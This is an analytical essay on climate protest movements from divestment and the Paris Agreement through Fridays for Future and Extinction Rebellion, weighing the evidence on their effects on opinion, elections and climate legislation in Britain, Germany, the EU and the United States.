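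The starting date is also a problem. Hoffman said that few journalists had written about cap-and-trade before McKibben, but it had been the subject of a national advertising war in 2009. The bill had failed by 2011, so some of the increase may be a recovery from an unusual low. McKibben had also taken the arithmetic from financial analysts, so the financial language was not entirely a translation of his demand. He certainly made the arithmetic famous, and in 2015 the governor of the Bank of England warned insurers about stranded assets.

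In *Fossil fuel divestment and public climate change policy preferences*, Schwartz, Lendway and Nuri (2024) showed people in the United States, India and South Africa news about divestment, including a mock article on 1,000 organisations that were considering it. They found surprisingly little evidence that the news increased support for climate policy. The divestment campaign seems to have changed how investors and journalists discussed fossil fuels more than it changed what voters wanted done about them.

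### The People's Climate March

On 21 September 2014, two days before a UN climate summit, about 400,000 people by the organisers' estimate marched through New York. It was the world's largest climate demonstration until then. More than 1,500 organisations took part, including trade unions, churches and groups from poor neighbourhoods near power plants and motorways. This coalition was closer to the alliance Skocpol had recommended than anything in the campaign for the Senate bill, although it formed around a march, a tactic she doubted would move Congress. The organisers made no specific policy demand, which made it easy for everyone to join but left no way to tell whether the march had succeeded.

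Obama told the summit, "Our citizens keep marching. We cannot pretend we do not hear them." Seven weeks later, he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, jointly announced new emissions targets. American and Chinese officials had been negotiating since the spring, so the timing makes the march look more influential than it was.

### The Paris Agreement

In December 2015 nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which kept Copenhagen's system of national pledges and added rules for revising and checking them. Its goal is to hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and has to submit a new one every five years that is supposed to go further than the last. Countries also have to report their emissions for outside experts to review. Starting in 2023, governments assess their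 combined progress every five years.

Under Kyoto, the country in the earlier example had to limit its emissions to 92 million tonnes a year, and when it emitted 97 million it had to buy allowances or credits for the difference. Under Paris, it sets its own limit, which could be 92 million tonnes or a higher or lower figure. If it chooses 92 million and emits 97 million, it does not have to buy anything to cover the excess. Other governments and its own voters can see that it missed its target, and the drafters hoped that embarrassment would partly replace a penalty.

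American politics explains much of this design. A treaty with binding targets would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, which had voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. On the last day, American lawyers noticed "shall" where they had expected "should" in the clause on rich countries setting economy-wide targets. The French hosts treated the word as a typing error and changed it, so Obama could join without Senate approval.

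The drawback was that nobody ensured the pledges together would limit warming to 2°C. In the decision they adopted alongside the Paris Agreement, governments noted that the pledges would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, when the 2°C limit required about 40 billion.

Diplomacy between the United States and China probably did the most to make the Paris Agreement possible. In their 2014 announcement, the United States promised to cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and China promised for the first time that its emissions would peak, around 2030. American opponents of Kyoto had always pointed to China's lack of a limit, and other developing countries had used it to justify having no limits themselves. By the time Obama rejected Keystone XL, more than 150 countries responsible for almost 90% of emissions had submitted plans.

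Cheaper renewable energy made those plans easier to write. The price of solar panels had fallen by roughly three quarters since 2009, and Obama could say that wind or sun was already the cheapest source of power in parts of the United States. Smog in Chinese cities was making people ill and angry, which gave China its own reason to burn less coal. These changes depended little on marches, though environmental campaigners in Germany and elsewhere had pushed for the early subsidies that helped solar power grow.

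The best-documented link between protest and the Paris Agreement is Keystone XL. Obama announced his rejection of the pipeline less than a month before the conference and tied it to American leadership there. The World Resources Institute welcomed the decision as a signal to the negotiators in *Pres. Obama Rejection of Keystone Pipeline Should "Reverberate" in Paris Climate Talks* (2015). The rejection may have made the American promises more believable, but it came too late to explain the pledges, most of which had already been submitted. Protesters in the streets of Paris put little pressure on the conference, because the French government had banned the main march after the terrorist attacks of 13 November.

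Small island states had the most influence on the 1.5°C aim. In 2009 their alliance had asked for that limit and for greenhouse gases below 350 parts per million, which Hansen and his co-workers judged in *Young People's Burden* (2016) to be only moderately stricter than 1.5°C. In Paris, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a "high ambition coalition" that came to include the European Union, the United States and, near the end, Brazil. The coalition made it awkward for large developing countries to claim that they spoke for the poor. The islands got 1.5°C into the text, while rich countries secured a statement that the agreement's article on climate damage gave no basis for compensation.

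Island states would have asked for a 1.5°C limit without 350.org, since their land was at stake. But the group had spent six years making a similar limit familiar, and the islands could point to public support that they had lacked before 2009. Few scientists had closely studied the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C, so governments asked the IPCC for a report on it, due in 2018.

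## 2018–2019: The school strikes and Extinction Rebellion

On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, skipped school and sat outside the Swedish parliament. She returned every school day for three weeks, until the general election, and posted about it on Instagram and Twitter, according to the University of Tartu's *Who follows in the steps of Greta Thunberg*. She then went on strike every Friday. On 8 October the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments had requested in Paris. On 31 October a new British group, Extinction Rebellion (XR), gathered outside Parliament in London and declared itself in rebellion against the government. Kalaugher (2019), in *Climate scientist or climate activist*, puts the crowd at roughly 1,500, while Carvalho and Gardner, in *Extinction Rebellion*, put it at around 1,000. The protesters blocked a main road, and police arrested fifteen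 of them.

The IPCC's report did not start either protest. Thunberg began seven weeks before it came out, and XR's founders had been planning since the previous winter. They held about 60 public talks around Britain between March and October, according to DeSmog's *Extinction Rebellion and the School Strikes*. But the report gave both groups a scientific authority to quote and a memorable date, 2030, and the protests gave people frightened by the report something to do. Scott Archer-Nicholls, an atmospheric chemist at Cambridge, told Kalaugher that after reading it he felt he could not "stand idly by". He went to observe XR's protests the following April and ended up advising the group on its scientific claims.

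XR also had some luck with publicity. Its early talks had attracted mostly people who were already activists. Then in mid-October the columnist George Monbiot mentioned the group in the *Guardian*, and the next day the American senator Bernie Sanders shared the article online. Thunberg became famous in December, when she told the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, "We have run out of excuses and we are running out of time."

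### The report on 1.5°C and the "twelve years"

According to the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018), human activity had already warmed the planet by about 1°C, and warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. In models that kept warming to about 1.5°C, net carbon dioxide emissions typically fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Models that kept warming below 2°C allowed more time, with emissions falling by about 25% by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2070.

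The extra half degree would do a lot of damage. In the summary for policymakers, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would have no sea ice in summer about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C.

On the day of publication, the *Guardian* ran the headline *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). The *Washington Post* said the world had "barely 10 years", as Carbon Brief's *Scientists urge deep rapid change to limit warming* (2018) noted.

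*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the 12-year figure to the IPCC's forecast that the world would reach 1.5°C of warming 12 to 34 years from 2018. The slogan kept only the lower figure. Myles Allen, the lead author responsible for that forecast, explained the lower figure in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). On his best estimate, the planet had just passed 1°C and was warming by a little over 0.2°C per decade, so it would reach 1.5°C around 2040. But it might already have warmed by 1.2°C and be warming by 0.25°C per decade, in which case the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years. Even then, Allen wrote, most of the teenagers on strike would hardly experience 2030 as Armageddon, and he wondered what they would think when that year came.

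Many campaigners instead meant that governments had 12 years to act. Allen thought this was misleading too, because cuts have to begin at once if emissions are to fall to about half their present level by 2030. Even then, the chance of staying below 1.5°C is only between one in two and two in three. Further effort would still be worthwhile if the target were missed, because each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that today's teenagers may have to remove from the air, which would cost £8 trillion at £200 a tonne.

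Other IPCC authors also objected. Beto O'Rourke, a Democratic presidential candidate, had said that scientists unanimously gave the world no more than 12 years to take "incredibly bold action". In an Associated Press fact check of his claim, carried by Sentinel Colorado (2019), James Skea, who co-chaired the report, said, "The hotter it gets, the worse it gets, but there is no cliff edge." The news site ThinkProgress defended O'Rourke by citing Natalie Mahowald, another of the report's authors, who had called 12 years a "robust number for trying to cut emissions". Her comment is a reasonable defence of the number, but not of O'Rourke's claim that this was "our final chance".

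Asayama and colleagues worried that, to meet a deadline, politicians might let warming pass 1.5°C and promise to bring it down later, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, which would do nothing to reduce emissions. The researchers also feared that the public would decide scientists had cried wolf if 2030 came without a catastrophe, and they blamed the IPCC and most climate scientists for staying silent. Skea and Allen had spoken out months earlier, though as individuals. With total carbon dioxide emissions still rising in 2026, a 45% cut by 2030 is practically out of reach, so the fear about crying wolf will soon be tested. But the slogan fit on a placard better than "between 2030 and 2052" would have, and its critics concede that it spread a sense of urgency.

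### Fridays for Future

The weekly school strike was easy to copy because a pupil needed no money or training and could strike alone outside a town hall. Izzy Warren, a 15-year-old striker in London, told DeSmog that the strikers emphasised decentralisation so strongly because young people cannot travel much. Local and national groups used different names, such as Youth for Climate, but all were clearly linked to Thunberg's Fridays for Future. They coordinated global strikes in March, May, September and November 2019.

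The school strikers' main demands were that politicians listen to the science and follow the Paris Agreement. De Moor and colleagues report that when critics asked for actual policies, activists replied that it was unfair to expect young citizens to have ready-made solutions. That is a fair answer from teenagers, but it leaves difficult choices open. For example, every IPCC pathway that kept warming to about 1.5°C relied on removing between 100 billion and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century. How much to rely on removal depends partly on what people are willing to give up now, which climate scientists cannot decide for them.

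An earlier British campaign, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, had demanded a specific law and got the Climate Change Act of 2008. "Listen to the science" could attract far more people because few had reason to disagree with it. De Moor and colleagues doubted that this message would be enough to sustain the movement, and thought the strikers might eventually need a clearer idea of the future they wanted.

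### Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion began as one campaign of Rising Up!, a small network of experienced British activists whose earlier climate campaigns had mostly attracted little attention. In December 2017 one of them, Roger Hallam, wrote a strategy paper that challenged a common belief among environmental groups that frightening people about climate change made them stop paying attention. Many of these groups preferred to talk about jobs and renewable energy. Hallam accepted that this might be so for most people, but he expected the truth to terrify 1% to 5% of people into action. He wanted to ask people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison.

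XR demanded that the government tell the truth about the climate, reach net zero by 2025 while halting biodiversity loss, and set up a citizens' assembly, a body of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence and recommend policy. The 2025 target was about 25 years earlier than in the IPCC's pathways. Lorraine Whitmarsh, an environmental psychologist at Cardiff, told Kalaugher that most scientists thought reaching net zero so soon was neither possible nor necessary. The American climate scientist Ken Caldeira objected even to the group's name, because he did not think climate change threatened humans with extinction. Both sympathised with XR's broader aims. Archer-Nicholls pointed out that exaggeration was a particular problem for a group whose first demand was to tell the truth.

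The two movements differed over who should decide climate policy. A large majority of surveyed school strikers agreed that the government must do what climate scientists say even if most people are opposed. XR wanted an assembly of ordinary people to make the decisions, but it had already chosen the deadline, so the assembly would mainly have decided how to meet it.

XR's main tactic was planned mass arrest. Earlier environmental direct action usually depended on small groups who trusted each other and took the police by surprise. *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) explains that XR announced its blockades in advance and invited everyone. The police could either leave the protesters alone, and the centre of the capital would stay blocked, or arrest thousands of people, which would fill the cells and raise costs. Hallam wanted to force the state to choose between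 mass repression and negotiation.

In April 2019 thousands of people occupied four sites in central London, including Oxford Circus and Waterloo Bridge, for ten days to two weeks, depending on the account. The Metropolitan Police made 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people. About 900 faced charges, and their hearings continued into the autumn. XR's protests were expensive to police, and Parliament declared a climate emergency soon afterwards. But the authorities coped, mostly by imposing minor penalties, so the government never had to make the choice Hallam described.

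XR has no formal members, and anyone who accepts its core principles can act in its name. This helped it spread quickly, and groups in at least 34 other countries joined the April protests. The American branch added a fourth demand, for racial and Indigenous justice. Groups in undemocratic countries tend to avoid mass arrests and big blockades. Carvalho and Gardner also see a more centralised side to XR and cite scholars who accuse it of sometimes putting efficiency before internal democracy.

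### The 3.5% figure

XR's founders drew on a 2011 study of civil resistance by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They concluded from it that non-violent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, and that a campaign needs the active support of only 3.5% of the population to change a political system. In Britain that would be about 2.3 million people.

According to Carvalho and Gardner, other scholars have objected that XR treated a pattern in past campaigns as a law of nature, and that the cases came from undemocratic countries, where campaigners were trying to bring down a regime. A dictator can fall within days if soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, and the campaign has then achieved its goal. An elected government facing a crowd of the same size still has its majority in parliament, and can point out that 96.5% of the population stayed at home. Cutting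 emissions to zero would also take decades of legislation under several governments. A campaign that can bring out 3.5% of a country probably also has many more sympathisers, and their support may explain more of its success than the size of the crowd.

In New Zealand, organisers estimated that 170,000 people, 3.5% of the population, joined the strike on 27 September 2019, according to 350.org's *7 million people demand action after week of climate strikes*. The country's political system carried on as before. A single day's march is a much weaker test than a sustained campaign of disobedience, but it shows that reaching 3.5% is not enough by itself.

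### How large the strikes were

Nobody made an official worldwide count. For the first global strike, on 15 March 2019, published estimates range from about one million people to the 1.9 million in SOAS's *Tipping points*. For the week of 20 to 27 September, 350.org gave a total of more than 7.6 million, while de Moor and colleagues use an estimate of six million. The week had two big days of action, so the totals probably include some people twice. DW reported that organisers in Berlin claimed more than 200,000 people on 20 September, while the authorities counted about half as many.

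Researchers who surveyed the marches also made independent estimates of their size in some cities. *Protest for a future II*, by de Moor, Uba and colleagues, estimates 100,000 to 270,000 people in Berlin, 40,000 to 50,000 in Stockholm, 12,000 in Warsaw and 136 in Oslo. Even if the true worldwide total was half of what 350.org claimed, it was still 3.8 million.

The September 2019 protests differed from earlier ones mainly in drawing large crowds in dozens of cities in the same week. By 350.org's figures, there were about 6,100 events in 185 countries, with an average of more than 1,200 people at each. The group's day of action in 2009 had reached nearly as many countries, but many of those events were very small. The New York march in 2019 drew about 250,000 people, fewer than organisers had claimed for the People's Climate March there in 2014.

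### Who took part

Researchers surveyed the strikers in 13 European cities in March and 19 cities, mostly in Europe, in September. At each march, one researcher picked people by counting rows, and a colleague gave them a flyer with a link to a questionnaire. This stopped interviewers from approaching only people who looked friendly. But most people did not respond, and the researchers left out the youngest children for ethical reasons.

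Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues report in *Protest for a future* that half of the respondents in March were 21 or younger, and that 66% of the school students were female. About 38% of the school students had never demonstrated before, compared with roughly 10% of participants at other demonstrations. But 71% of the students had at least one parent with a university degree. In September the organisers explicitly invited adults, and the median age rose to 28. Women and girls still made up 59% of the marchers.

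XR's protesters were older, with an average age of 41. Saunders and colleagues interviewed 303 of them in London in April and October 2019, received 232 completed questionnaires, and compared the results with a survey of two ordinary climate marches in 2009 and 2010. About 10% of XR's protesters had never demonstrated before, twice the share at the earlier marches, even though XR was asking people to risk arrest. Of the 144 defendants whose hearings the researchers observed, only two had previous convictions for protest. People over 55 were more common among the defendants than in the crowd. One of them, a woman born in 1942, told the court that she "couldn't in conscience stand aside".

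Hallam had wanted XR to reach people who never join environmental causes, including people on the right, but the surveys suggest it mostly failed. About 86% of the protesters surveyed had a degree or were studying for one, twice the share among British adults of working age, and almost none supported the Conservative Party. XR recruited new protesters mainly from people who already agreed with it.

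### What was new

Farrer, Doyle and Smith (2023) call the British XR an important new chapter in the history of environmental protest. De Moor and colleagues are more cautious in their comparison with earlier campaigns. Students had already held a climate strike on the first day of the Paris conference in 2015, and environmentalists had used civil disobedience for decades. The two movements drew unusually large numbers of people, including many newcomers and girls, and relied more on disobedience than earlier campaigns had. But de Moor and colleagues think the biggest change was in whom the protesters addressed and how they talked about the problem.

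Before and after Paris, many activists had turned away from governments. They promoted divestment, blockaded German coal mines or worked on local solutions. Fridays for Future and XR went back to making demands of governments, although few of their supporters trusted politicians to solve the problem without pressure. Both movements also tried to sound politically neutral, and one of XR's principles was "we avoid blaming and shaming".

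This neutrality made the movements easier to join, but somebody would still have to pay for what they demanded. Within a month of XR's launch, de Moor, Doherty and Hayes (2018) called XR a potent campaign in *The ‘new’ climate politics of Extinction Rebellion?*, but warned that it would have to confront the political challenges of climate change as well as the moral ones.

### Why the wave came in 2018 and how it stopped

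The historian Alice Bell told DeSmog that climate change seems to have a "moment" about once a decade, and recalled the protests and Live Earth concerts of the 2000s. Several things favoured another in 2018. Governments had made a promise in the Paris Agreement that protesters could hold them to, and the IPCC had just described how far they were from keeping it. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 2.7% that year, the fastest increase for some time. Archer-Nicholls also mentioned two British summers that had felt too hot.

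Most of these conditions would have frustrated climate campaigners without necessarily bringing millions of people onto the streets. The student strike of 2015 had a world summit to draw attention to it, but it did not grow into a comparable movement. Thunberg was probably one difference, because other teenagers could imitate her the following Friday. In March 2019, 45% of the school students in the survey said she had influenced their decision to join. Her influence had weakened by September, but by then established organisations were helping the strikers. 350.org listed 73 trade unions and 820 civil society groups as supporters of that month's strikes. XR had spent months preparing people to take part before the news coverage arrived. Max Berger, who co-founded the American organiser-training group Momentum, told Drilled that movements which grow without such planning tend to fall apart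 quickly.

The Covid-19 pandemic stopped the mass protests in early 2020. School closures made walkouts impossible, and XR's plan to fill police cells made little sense during an epidemic. Fridays for Future moved many of its protests online, where they were much easier to ignore. It is hard to know whether the strikes would have kept growing without the pandemic. In the cities that researchers surveyed twice, strikers' hopes that policy could deal with climate change had already fallen slightly between March and September 2019. XR's network survived, with more than 1,000 local groups in over 80 countries by 2024, but by then some of its British activists had moved to smaller and more disruptive groups.

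## What the protests of 2018 and 2019 changed

During 2019, the share of Germans who named environmental protection as one of the country's most pressing issues rose from about 10% to almost 60%, according to *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024). Fabel and colleagues also found that the average local newspaper published 590 more climate articles that year than in 2018, and that the increase was larger where more people had joined the school strikes.

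Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024), in *From Streets to Ballots*, found that climate protests also raised Google searches and media coverage in the United States and Europe. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites research showing a jump in searches across 46 countries after the 2019 strikes. The fund pays for protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but there is little serious dispute that the strikes got attention.

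The protests' effect on public opinion is harder to measure. Worried people are more likely to march, so worry can cause protests as well as follow from them. The IPCC's report on 1.5°C and a very hot summer in 2018 also raised concern. Climate concern in Germany had been growing since 2013, five years before Thunberg's first strike, according to Franziska Holz of DIW Berlin, an economic research institute. The better studies therefore compare people or places that differed in their exposure to protest but in little else.

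### Concern before and after a protest

Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, found such a difference in the diary of a survey company. Their method works like this:

1. They listed the climate protests that reached the main evening news on Germany's two public broadcasters. This gave 17 events between 2016 and 2020. Six were Fridays for Future strikes, and most of the others were actions by Ende Gelände, a group that blockades coal mines.
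2. They took answers from a long-running survey of about 15,000 households, which asks people every year how concerned they are about the consequences of climate change. Its interviewers work all year round, on a schedule fixed well in advance.
3. They compared 12,633 answers from the two weeks before a protest with 11,933 from the two weeks after. Someone interviewed on 12 September 2019 had not yet seen the strike of 20 September, and someone interviewed on 26 September had. Which of the two groups a person fell into was more or less chance.
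4. They checked that the groups were alike in age, education, politics and so on, and adjusted for unusual weather, elections and UN climate conferences.
5. They repeated the comparison with invented protest dates and with other worries. The invented dates had no effect. Of nine other worries, only concern about crime rose significantly.

Brehm and Gruhl found that the share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. The increase came from people moving from no concern to some, and the share with great concern did not detectably rise. Blockades had a slightly larger effect than marches (1.6 points against 1.0), but the difference is well within the margin of error. Concern did not fall significantly in any group, and among right-leaning people it rose by 3 points.

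That effect is small, but it could not have been much larger, since 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015. Together with the jump from 10% to almost 60%, this suggests that the strikes mostly made climate change a higher priority for people who already worried about it.

Another limitation is that the method counts people interviewed in early September 2019 as "before the protest", although they had already lived through nine months of school strikes. If concern built up gradually over the year, comparing neighbouring fortnights would miss most of it. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since it was statistically significant in the first two weeks and again in the fifth and sixth, but not in between. Finally, the survey measured only concern, and people may well worry more about the climate after a blockade while also disliking the blockaders or opposing a carbon tax.

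### The April rebellion and British opinion

The share of British adults who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% before it occupied central London in April 2019 to half afterwards. Kenward and Brick (2024) measured this in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* by questioning the same people before, during and after the occupation. They started with 832 people and had 442 left at the end.

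Environmental concern rose slightly. Dissatisfaction with the government's climate policy did not change. Average support for the disruption did not change either, but people became more divided over it.

To find out whether the rebellion had caused any of this, Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment with 1,441 other people. It began five hours after the first roads closed, when few would have seen much coverage. Participants watched a BBC report on the protest, watched a video made by XR, or read a *Daily Mail* article, while a control group watched a BBC item about the location of Shakespeare's house. None of the coverage raised average concern about the environment. XR's video made people more dissatisfied with the government and much more willing to support disruption (by 0.6 of a standard deviation), but it barely increased their intention to take part in activism (by 0.1).

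So the cause of the rise in concern remains open. The school strikes were going on at the same time, and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change during the occupation. Other evidence makes it more likely that XR played a role. In polls asking for the country's three most important issues, the share choosing the environment rose from about 17% just before the rebellion to about 27% just after. *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (Kountouris and Williams, 2022) compared survey answers from around the same dates, much as Brehm and Gruhl did, and found that opposition to national climate measures fell, according to Kenward and Brick's summary.

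XR funded Kenward and Brick's study, and Kenward took part in the rebellion. But they published their data, registered most of their hypotheses before analysing it, and reported several results that XR would not have wanted. Nearly half the sample dropped out, but this is less worrying than it might be because the main changes already appear in the second round.

The results cannot be due to people dropping out after that, but losing 35% of participants after the first round may have made the remaining sample less typical of the country.

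### Votes for the German Greens

Most school strikers were too young to vote, so any effect on elections had to come through adults. Fabel and colleagues looked for such an effect in 960 county-level results from European, federal and state elections in Germany between 2019 and 2021. They located 3,906 climate protests in 2019 and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people had travelled from each county to join them. Where participation was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between counties), the Greens' share of the vote rose by an extra 0.76 percentage points, about a twentieth of their average share of 15.4%. The votes came from other major parties, with little sign of higher turnout.

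Places with many environmentalists have both more protesters and more Green voters. Fabel and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying changes, so a county that had always voted Green counted as evidence only if its Green vote grew faster than in the rest of its state. Environmental concern could still have been growing anyway in some counties, so they also used rainfall. In counties that had more rain than usual on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike, fewer people joined that strike and later ones. Rain that day should affect votes in May only through its effect on protest, so if the wetter counties moved less towards the Greens, lower participation in the strikes is the likely reason.

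The wet counties did move less. This method gives a gain of 0.43 points, with an error range from almost zero to 0.85. A more standard version of the calculation gives 2.3 points, but its error range is so wide that it includes zero. The rainfall evidence supports the main result but doesn't give a precise estimate of its size.

Parents seem to have been important to the protests' political effect. In a survey of 76,563 people, those with children at home were more likely to say they would switch to the Greens where local participation in the protests was high, but those without children were not. Teenagers may have persuaded their parents, though nobody observed those conversations.

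António Valentim, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in a working paper that compares how the Green vote changed in places with and without Fridays for Future protests. It rose more in places with protests, and most in those with repeated protests. Climate Emergency Fund puts the effect at 2.16%, plus about 0.5% for each further protest. The comparison assumes that, without the protests, the Green vote would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of place, which is the same assumption that caused problems in the Kyoto studies. According to ICS-ULisboa's abstract of the work, *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, the effect also appears in other countries but does not extend to other environmentally friendly behaviour. Hussain and colleagues likewise found that the March strikes raised support for Green parties in the European elections that May.

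These effects are probably real but modest. Maria Waldinger, one of Fabel's co-authors, said in a press release from the ifo Institute (2022), a research institute in Munich, that Fridays for Future "clearly led to political 'climate change'". That wording is strong for a gain of less than one percentage point. However, these studies compare counties, so they cannot detect anything that affected every county alike. For example, people in villages without strikers also saw Thunberg on the evening news, and if that changed votes equally everywhere, the studies would not show it.

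Some of the Greens' popularity was also temporary. In late 2019 they were polling level with the conservatives, as *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) noted. In the September 2021 federal election they won 14.8% of the vote, against 24.1% for the conservatives. This was still the Greens' best federal result, and it took them into government.

### Britain: a declaration and a law

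On 1 May 2019, a week after XR left the streets of London, the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring a climate emergency. The motion met part of XR's first demand, but it was not binding. Months later, PoliticsHome asked the minister Zac Goldsmith, who had backed the motion, whether the government should declare an emergency too, and he avoided the question.

In June 2019, Parliament raised the legally binding 2050 target in the Climate Change Act of 2008 from an 80% cut in emissions to 100%. Governments have to set five-year limits on emissions until then, and campaigners can challenge their plans in court. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net-zero strategy did not meet the act's requirements.

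The new target came from the Climate Change Committee, the expert body that the 2008 act had created. Ministers asked for its advice on 15 October 2018, a week after the IPCC report and two weeks before XR's first protest. The committee recommended net zero by 2050 on 2 May 2019, the day after the emergency declaration. It estimated the yearly cost in 2050 at 1–2% of national income, and Parliament had already accepted a cost in that range for the weaker target. Ministers never seriously considered XR's deadline of 2025.

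So the advice was on its way before the protests began, but the protests may have made the government act on it faster. Philip Hammond, the chancellor, warned that the target would cost more than £1 trillion. In an ordinary year, such a warning from the Treasury might have led to months of further study, but the law was in force eight weeks after the committee reported, and no party forced a vote on it in the Commons.

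Nisbett, Spaiser and Leston-Bandeira (2024), in *Climate action or delay*, studied parliamentary debates from 2017 to 2022 and interviewed politicians and civil servants. They found that moral arguments for climate action increased during the protests and came to dominate. Their interviewees confirmed that the protests had helped bring about the net-zero law. Sinclair's *Protest and survive* quotes two of them, both independent politicians. One called XR "extremely influential" in persuading Theresa May's government to legislate so quickly. The other said that May wanted net zero as her legacy, and that XR and young people had helped to get it through Parliament.

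May had announced her resignation on 24 May, so she had her own reason to hurry. Interviews given years later are not enough to separate the effect of her deadline from that of the protests. Still, the evidence from Britain fits better than that from any other case with the idea that protesters sped up the adoption of a policy experts had designed. Without the protests, Parliament would probably have adopted the same target, perhaps a year or two later and after more argument.

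The protests also made climate change easier to talk about in Westminster. *From stealth to pragmatism* describes it as moving from an "outsider" issue, which politicians promoted by stealth, to a mainstream one. By 2023, when Green Alliance published *Sustaining the political mandate for climate action*, MPs were arguing more about how fast to act than whether to.

### Germany: a weak package and a strong ruling

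Angela Merkel's government presented its climate package on 20 September 2019, while hundreds of thousands of people were on strike across Germany. The government also had reasons to act apart from the protests. The coalition parties had promised a climate law for 2019 in their agreement of early 2018, before Thunberg began her school strike, and Germany was on course to miss its existing targets.

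The package included a law requiring emissions to fall 55% below the 1990 level by 2030, and a carbon price on heating and road fuel, starting at €10 a tonne. Economists advising the government had suggested about €50, and Fridays for Future called the package a failure. In December the government raised the starting price to €25 because it needed the consent of the upper house, where the Greens had influence through the state governments they belonged to. The Greens had joined most of those governments before 2019, but their poll ratings that autumn must have strengthened their bargaining position.

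The Constitutional Court went much further. In a decision published on 29 April 2021, it held that the climate law was partly unconstitutional because it did not say how emissions should fall after 2030. The court relied on a carbon budget from the government's environmental advisory council, which had used the IPCC's figures to estimate that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 as its share of a global effort to stay well below 2°C. Under the law, Germany would use up most of that by 2030, leaving little more than a year of emissions at the 2019 rate. Since almost everything people do still causes emissions, a government in the 2030s would have to restrict their freedom drastically to stay within the budget. The judges concluded that the law protected people's freedom in the 2020s by leaving the same people less freedom later.

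The judges did not find the 2030 target itself unlawful, and they accepted that the carbon budget was uncertain. Within weeks the government nevertheless proposed cutting emissions by 65% by 2030 and reaching climate neutrality by 2045, five years earlier than previously planned. Parliament passed the changes in June.

The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* places the ruling "following the FFF protests", which is chronologically correct. Luisa Neubauer, the best-known German striker, was also one of the complainants, which directly links the protests to the case. But environmental organisations did much of the legal work, and one group of complainants had gone to court in 2018, before the strikes grew large. Judges do not say whether protests influenced them, so any claim that the protests changed the ruling is a guess. The government's quick response is easier to explain, because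 an election was five months away and the Greens were briefly leading the polls.

### The European Green Deal

In November 2018, when the school strikes were still small, the European Commission published a strategy proposing that the EU become climate neutral by 2050. Its officials had based the strategy on their own modelling. Poland and three other member states blocked the target in June 2019.

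Green parties had historically strong results in Germany, France, Belgium and elsewhere in the European Parliament elections of May 2019. In July, Ursula von der Leyen, who needed the new Parliament's approval to become president of the European Commission, promised a European Green Deal within her first 100 days, a law to make the target of climate neutrality by 2050 binding, and a deeper cut in emissions by 2030. Parliament approved her by nine votes more than she needed. She presented the Green Deal that December, and by 2021 the EU had a law requiring neutrality by 2050 and a net emissions cut of 55% by 2030.

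There is decent evidence that the strikers produced the Green vote. The usual claim that this vote then produced the Green Deal is harder to support, because the Green group voted against von der Leyen. She won with the conservatives, most of the social democrats and the liberals. Those parties had seen the same election results and may have wanted a climate programme because of them, and von der Leyen said that young people on the streets had inspired her. So the protests plausibly turned a technical strategy into the new Commission's main project. But no study compares this with what a Commission president would have offered after fewer protests, and the 2050 target would have been under discussion in any case.

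### Sunrise, the Green New Deal and the Inflation Reduction Act

American campaigners instead worked through the Democratic Party. In November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House of Representatives, members of the Sunrise Movement, a youth group founded the year before, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the party's House leader. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to Congress, joined them. In February 2019 she and Edward Markey, a co-sponsor of the 2009 cap-and-trade bill, introduced a resolution calling for a Green New Deal. It proposed a ten-year national effort to cut emissions, with guaranteed jobs and health care for everyone.

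The Green New Deal resolution would not have had the force of law. The Republicans who controlled the Senate called a vote on it in March 2019 to embarrass the Democrats, most of whom abstained, and it lost 57 to 0. It had more influence as a standard for candidates, and most of the leading contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination endorsed it. Joe Biden stopped short of endorsing it, and the Sunrise Movement gave his first climate plan an F. After winning the nomination, he put Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash, on a panel to advise him on climate policy. He then proposed spending $2 trillion over four years, up from $1.7 trillion over ten in his earlier plan.

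In August 2022 Congress passed a smaller package, the Inflation Reduction Act, which provided about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. Democrats used the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, which some of their own senators had ruled out for climate in 2009. The vice president broke a 50–50 tie, so every Democratic senator had a veto. Joe Manchin of West Virginia used his to block a much larger bill, then negotiated the final one in private with the party's Senate leader. An interviewee in the New Statesman complained that the Green New Deal had been "watered down" into the act, though many powerful mechanisms remained.

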